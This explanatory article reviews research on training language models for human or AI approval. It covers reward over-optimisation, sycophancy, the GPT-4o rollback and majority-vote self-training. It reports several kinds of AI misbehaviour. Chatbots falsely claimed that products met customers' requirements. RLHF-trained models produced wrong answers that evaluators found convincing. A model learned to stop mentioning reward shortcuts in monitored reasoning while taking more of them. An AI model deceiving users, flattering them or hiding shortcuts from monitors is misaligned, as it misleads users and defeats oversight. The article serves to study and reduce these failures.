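They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each scenario, the customer had one firm requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an option that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price among the options that met the requirement, divided by the price paid.

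Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and, in the main experiments, the world model. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons to train two smaller Llama models as chatbots. "Immediate" raters judged the conversation alone, while "hindsight" raters also learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained the chatbots with both PPO, which uses a reward model's scores, and DPO, which uses the comparisons directly. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

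| Feedback | Training method | Average rating | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and PPO, the ratings were nearly perfect, but the customers' average score was −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The hindsight-trained chatbot truthfully said that none of the options had it.

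The effects extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training with immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after choosing, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

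| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. A person's first rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also had no detectable relationship to how well that person had done (*p* = 0.47), whereas the relationship was clear for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

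This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that turns out badly, and that training can exploit this. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 200 people saw only ten scenarios with replies generated in advance, and a few unusually bad replies could have influenced many of them. The simulated rater also needs more testing. In a separate study, it agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a rater with a true agreement rate of 75% would do the same about 6% of the time.

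Hindsight helps raters only with problems that the outcome reveals. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. She got what she needed, and the simulated result would not have revealed the cheaper option. When the researchers showed raters all the information, ratings and true scores moved closer together, but that is rarely possible outside an experiment.

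Simulated outcomes also have to be accurate. That is easier when the question is whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks, which is a matter of record, than when it is how a career change will turn out, which could take ten years to become clear. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to reflecting the full consequences when raters can look back on a longer period, and they acknowledge that complex, long-running situations need better simulations. They also argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, even when the world model is inaccurate, because its advice can't affect the simulated facts. But if the chatbot and the world model both wrongly classify an investment as safe, the simulated investor will be pleased with it, and so will the rater. Using the chatbot's own underlying model as the world model still gave a true score of 0.12 with PPO, so a rough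 simulation can be much better than none, at least for shopping advice.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks. A benchmark typically gives the model a prompt and two or more answers, and counts how often the model gives the best answer the highest reward. The meaning of that score depends on how the benchmark's creators decided which answer was best.

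*RewardBench 2* (2025) separates benchmarks that measure correctness from those that measure agreement with people or AI judges. RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RewardMATH measure correctness, and PPE has a part of each kind. A high score is evidence of accuracy when the task is to pick correct solutions to maths problems, but when the task is to pick the answers people liked, it shows that the model forecasts their preferences well.

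A perfectly truthful reward model could do badly at predicting which answer people prefer, and even a perfect forecaster would get some predictions wrong because people disagree. If 85% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two randomly chosen people will agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and no model can match a randomly chosen person's choice more than 85% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a human-checked dataset without AI tools matched the original labels 76–81% of the time.

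Some benchmarks avoid this ceiling by leaving out the disputed cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its examples because the raters couldn't agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) uses existing correct answers where it can and three expert raters for long, open-ended responses. Rewriting the raters' instructions increased unanimous judgments of correctness from 61% to 75%. Clearer instructions may have helped the raters spot mistakes, or just led them to apply the same rule. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues that the assumption of a single right label fails on subjective questions, where the disagreement is worth measuring.

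Reward models can also score well on accuracy benchmarks for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that in the original RewardBench, correct solutions to maths problems put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones used a different format, so a reward model could pick the right solution without checking the maths. GPT-4 had also chosen the "correct" answer to some of the chat questions, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The best models now score above 95% on RewardBench, so Wang and colleagues used the harder RM-Bench, where their own best model reached 82.4%.

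It is also unclear how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between reward models' rankings on the benchmark and their rankings when used to train a chatbot, and even lower correlations for two rival benchmarks. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between benchmark scores and success when the models guided an AI agent through tasks on websites. But that comparison covered only five models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, so even a crude test could probably have ranked them roughly correctly.

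## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A reward model forecasts the ratings a judge will give, so its forecast can be accurate even when the rating is mistaken. This becomes a problem when developers train a chatbot to score well on the reward model, because the chatbot writes the answers that get judged. Training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them. It also makes answers that the judge underrates less common, and so selects for mistakes in the chatbot's favour.

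### Picking the answer with the highest rating

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-*n* sampling. The chatbot writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating can be split into two parts:

rating = quality + error.

Two hypothetical judges rate answers. The noisy judge makes an independent error on every answer, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gullible judge is exactly right about 99% of answers, but the other 1% contain a trick, such as an invented statistic, that adds 10 points to the rating. Ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and answers with the trick have a quality of −1. The table shows the average result for the answer each judge picks.

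| Answers per prompt, *n* | Noisy judge: rating | Noisy judge: quality | Gullible judge: rating | Gullible judge: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.62 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.00 | −1.00 |

The noisy judge rates the chosen answer at twice its true quality, but the true quality keeps improving as the number of answers grows. The gullible judge does better at first. With 100 answers, though, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the judge always picks an answer that does. With 1,000 answers the trick is almost certain to appear, so the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random.

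The two judges have the same mean squared error, 1, on randomly chosen answers, so they would score equally on a test of how well they rate ordinary answers, although one is much safer to optimise against. The trick causes no problem for anyone who only has to forecast the gullible judge's ratings, because they can correctly predict a 9 if they spot it.

### Reward over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early OpenAI study of this effect, measured how far a developer could push a chatbot towards higher predicted ratings before its answers got worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against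 a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then checked it with *n* as high as 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the curve was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), and both the gains and the losses took a larger change in the answers.

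If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, like the noisy judge's, the gold score could never have fallen. Gao and colleagues conclude that some of the errors must have been of another kind. One possibility is a trick like the one that fools the gullible judge.

The gold model was itself a reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, trained to predict contractors' preferences. The experiment therefore measured a gap between two predictors of approval. If both models overrated confident answers, training the chatbot to sound more confident would have raised both scores and looked like an improvement. Real quality could have begun to fall well before the gold score did, or kept rising for longer if the gold model penalized good answers for being unusual.

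*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. This study also used an AI judge, GPT-4, so it doesn't show when people would have noticed the decline.

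### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this question with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a set of tests, 34 on average.

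The researchers used RLHF to train small language models of about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a couple of simple tests.

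Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to evaluate each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. Nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
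| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on both models' reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

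Before RLHF, the reading model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or argued first for one option and then for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. But it passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, while the earlier program often failed the first one.

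When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF in general, caused the problem.

The reading results are stronger evidence about ordinary RLHF than the programming results. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests is likely to produce programs that pass only easy tests, and a developer who had the other 32 tests would normally use them. The programming increase is also based on only ten students and is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading experiment). Evaluators with an hour would presumably have caught more of the mistakes in either task, but many of the people whose ratings train chatbots don't have that much time either.

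### How a mild preference for agreement grows

The best-studied error that training exploits is people's preference for agreement. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes or has done when it should disagree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

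Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief. The original model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

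exp(0.41*β*) = 1.5^*β*,

where *β* is the strength of optimisation. The chance that the chatbot agrees rises from 20% to 27% when *β* is 1, to 65% when it is 5, and to 94% when it is 10. By then the chatbot agrees far more consistently than the raters preferred agreement.

If a model is confident of the facts and originally agrees 1% of the time, the same training at *β* = 5 raises that to only 7%. The model is more likely to give in on questions where it was already unsure, which are also questions where its user may need an independent opinion.

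It isn't always enough to ask which answer most raters prefer. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, while in the tenth the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% choose it. Agreement still wins 54% of the votes. But what matters for the average reward is the average log-odds:

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09.

This is negative, so gentle optimisation would make the chatbot agree less. Strong optimisation could still make it agree more, because the effect of strong optimisation depends mostly on the few answers with the highest rewards.

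Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-*n* sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

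Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, though they haven't tested this. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. This is an extreme case of a shared population, since the person whose belief is in question also decides whether the chatbot was right to challenge it.

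### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this and other changes, such as newer data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the increase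 in sycophancy they caused.

OpenAI tested the new version before releasing it, but had no test specifically for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and it did well on the standard evaluations. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and a few worried about its tone, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it.

That trial was a weak check on the training because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial, so its success in the trial adds little information. The expert testers' unease was more informative because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

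The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change, like the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiments, should help when users later find out that the advice was bad.

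### Effects on users' judgment

Users who ask a model for advice about a personal conflict may never find out who was right, because no later event has to reveal it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models' responses contradicted that verdict in 51% of them on average.

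The forum's vote is also an evaluator's verdict, and it could be harsh or mistaken. Because the study used only posts from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even if it is honest. Still, the forum seems unlikely to have been wrong in half of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

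Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a made-up dilemma and either a sycophantic or a more critical AI reply. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Made-up dilemma | Own conflict |
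|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. So they gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less inclined to apologise or make amends, and training a chatbot on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

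The second experiment doesn't show how many people were misled, because the researchers heard only one side of each conflict and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also asked participants what they intended to do but didn't check whether they did it. Still, participants were randomly assigned to the two chatbots, so the difference in their views came from the conversation rather than the conflicts they brought. This is influence in the sense used for forecasts, because the chatbot's answer changes the user's opinion of the conflict, and the user then rates the answer in light of that changed opinion.

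### Hiding shortcuts from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn a reward without completing the task as intended. If approval also depends on this reasoning, training can teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes, for example, a training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

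If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

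In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. That run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

A safer way to measure shortcuts is to look at what models do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

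### What approval training gets right

Raters usually prefer good answers to bad ones, so moderate training on their approval can make a chatbot more useful. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept the gain. On most of the questions studied by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models gave higher scores to answers that corrected the user, and optimising for those scores made the answers more truthful. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw common misconceptions from people and models. That gain doesn't depend on whether users felt satisfied, though some of it may have come from the example answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote rather than from their ratings.

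Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Larger reward models helped too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no clear formula for the effect of data, so developers couldn't use it to work out how many comparisons they need. More comparisons from the same raters also make the reward model better at predicting those raters' judgements, including their mistakes.

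Developers can also correct the reward directly. In the example with the false belief, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every answer that agrees would keep the chatbot's rate of agreement at 20%, however strong the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. They haven't trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty made best-of-*n* answers less sycophantic. The penalty requires a second system that can recognise agreement, even when a chatbot only hints at it or leaves out evidence against the user's view. Training will favour answers that agree in ways this system misses.

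Better instructions to raters should help most when raters can see a problem in an answer but don't mark the answer down for it. A rater who knows that the user is wrong can easily follow an instruction to prefer the answer that corrects the user. The InstructGPT raters worked under nearly the opposite rule, since they had to put helpfulness first.

Instructions help less with mistakes that raters fail to notice. The evaluators in the reading experiment knew their job was to find the correct answer, and they earned $3 when they got it right and $1.50 when they didn't. They still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF. They needed more time, or help checking the evidence.

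## AI systems graded by AI systems

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model to grade answers. Sometimes the grader is the same model that wrote the answers, or a closely related one. This is the closest AI parallel to forecasters resolving their own questions, because the grader may well make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

### Rewarding the most common answer

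In the simplest version, a model answers the same question many times and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that give this answer earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained models on a test's questions without its answers. They sampled 64 responses to each question to find the most common answer and used 32 of them for training. The method resembles the game in which two players score by typing the same word, except that all the players are copies of one model.

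Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives five independent responses. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68.

For a model that is right 40% of the time, the chance is only 32%. With 65 responses instead of five, the chance is about 95% for the first model and 5% for the second, so a larger vote helps the first and hurts the second.

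The rewards follow the same pattern. With five responses, a right answer from the first model earns the reward 82% of the time and a wrong answer 52%, so training makes right answers more common. For the second model the two figures are reversed, so training makes wrong answers more common.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* how this builds up over repeated training. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96%, whether or not it is correct. They prove that if the answer that wins the first vote keeps winning, the model ends up always giving it.

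Maths problems usually have many possible wrong answers, which makes more of the rewards correct. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for high-school students, the majority answer of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the true answers. Suppose that, of 100 responses, 17 agree on a wrong answer, 5 are correct, and 78 are scattered over other wrong answers. The program wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly gives nothing to the 5, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 78.

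Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it helps explain why training works on hard questions. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because in the example 78% of the rewards are right but every response that earns a point is wrong.

### How much of the gain is better maths

The gains were still large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, went from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes worked almost as well as training it on the true answers.

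Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 620. It may largely have learned to state an answer and stop. On the hardest problems it improved less, from 22% to 39%.

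### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of maths problems and tested it on problems from other sources. On two of the collections, voting at first worked about as well as true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

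A model that always answers 1 always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible reward. Forecasters paid for matching answers could do the same by agreeing on a number in advance. The model came to answer this way without planning to, because training reinforced whatever increased agreement.

Later studies found the same rise and fall elsewhere. He and colleagues tried five rewards that a model can generate for itself, including voting and several measures of confidence. When they rewarded the probability the model gave to its whole response, the responses became very short, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty about each word led to repetition. The model degraded more gradually with voting, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

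*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed towards giving a single answer. All these models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might take longer to collapse.

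Researchers have found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers. Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented a collapse within their training budget, even when they chose those problems by how often the model's answers agreed. The method in *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on a rephrased version of each question. In tests on three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate while the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply.

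Collapse also depends on the number of questions. In experiments of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Shafayat's group suggests that a model trained on a small set soon settles on an answer to each question, after which there is nothing left to reward.

None of this shows the developer which of the settled answers are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a vote into noise from sampling too few responses and bias in the answer the model gives most often. As with the lockdown panels, more responses remove only the noise, and the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check by using tools that can correct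 a common wrong answer before training makes it more common.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Some of the models that Zuo and colleagues trained beat their own original majority vote, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. This could not happen if voting only strengthened a model's existing answer to each question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training step combines the changes suggested by a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiments. They estimate that a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in how the model answers it.

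If 64 wrong votes all push the model in the same direction, their combined push is 64 times the size of one, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is only about 8 times (√64). Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes on maths problems behave like unrelated pushes, while the true answers push in the same direction.

They tested the explanation by deliberately corrupting the rewards and measuring how closely the direction of training matched that of training on true answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the match at about 1. Reversing 20% systematically, by penalizing long correct responses and rewarding short incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction. Whether the mistakes followed a pattern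 mattered much more than how many there were, and this was also the difference between the noisy judge and the gullible one.

Training on correct votes for some questions could therefore fix wrong answers to others. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

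True answers still worked better. The table shows the gains on all 500 problems after 20 steps.

| Measure | Gain from training on votes | Gain from training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a majority of 64 responses | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Voting improved single responses nearly as much as true answers did, but it barely improved the majority answer. Most of its benefit therefore came from the model giving its most common answer more consistently, and a smaller part came from that answer being right more often.

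He and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But this meant there were no other problems in the batch to correct a mistake. When they tested for effects on other problems, they too found that a model trained on problems it kept getting wrong could start solving two problems it had never seen.

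The cancellation also suggests why long training is dangerous. Learning to answer 1 to everything is the same change whatever the question, so updates in that direction add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, too few to tell how long the errors keep cancelling. Even so, errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the model's mistakes on different questions have a common source.

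### Training against known answers

Researchers could see these failures because they had the answers to the maths problems. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell. A developer training a model to give career advice would have seen only the rising reward. He and colleagues suggest predicting how much a model would gain from training on true answers from the number of steps before collapse, and say this method doesn't require true answers. But they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those based on the true answers, so measuring it that way does require them.

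A verifiable reward doesn't drift as the model changes. Rahman and colleagues found that eight maths problems with known answers were enough to raise a small maths-trained Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 30 points. Eight problems raised a small Llama model's accuracy by only 11 points, although it got close to its best training score after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen. The reward checked only the final answer, and many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it was memorising. When the researchers first trained a Llama model on more maths text and worked examples, it improved with eight problems and also with majority votes.

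Even a poor answer key can be useful. Rahman's group replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common mistakes. Replacing 30% made little difference in most cases, and the Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% replaced. Even a poor fixed key doesn't reward the model for answering 1 to everything.

Developers can get some of the same protection by collecting the votes once, from the original model, and never updating them. Shafayat and colleagues found this stable and about as effective as using fresh votes. But Wilson and colleagues reported that such votes produce much less of the useful change, even though they are nearly as accurate as fresh ones.

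Forecasting questions that have already resolved could supply a verifiable reward as well. The developer would ask the model for a probability and calculate its Brier score from the outcome. Voting would be a particularly bad substitute. Suppose certain events happen 60% of the time and the model answers "yes" in 60% of its responses. Voting would push it towards always answering "yes", which is equivalent to a forecast of 100% and has an expected Brier loss of 0.4. Scoring against outcomes would favour a forecast of 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.24.

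The developer would need many questions, because a forecast of 100% outscores the better forecast on six out of ten. The model would also learn to predict the resolver's mistakes, such as those the Gemini agents made on obscure events.

A model can sometimes grade itself safely if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Few requests for advice are as easy to check as these puzzles. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it worked. Its grading became less accurate around training step 200, as it began to exploit its own grading mistakes, but then partly recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

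### Judges that favour related models

When nobody can check an answer, developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. Such judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. It matters most for self-rewarding models, which write several answers, grade them and train on the grades, because each version's preferences then shape the next version's training.

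Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a less obvious form of this bias, in which the judge favours a model trained on the judge's writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

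The preference leakage score compares two judges. Suppose each gives its own student a win rate of 62%, while the other judge gives that student 38%. Each judge's figure for its own student is 24% higher than the 50% average, so the score is 24%. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers.

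| Relation between the writer and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The score fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying the large model's answers. Learning from choices is closer to RLHF. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, and larger on writing.

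It is less clear how much of this is bias. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is wrong. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% and 1.7% with the two kinds of student, while every pair that included Gemini scored at least 16%. GPT-4o and Llama may simply have had similar preferences that differed from Gemini's. A judge might also favor its student's style for a good reason, such as clearer answers.

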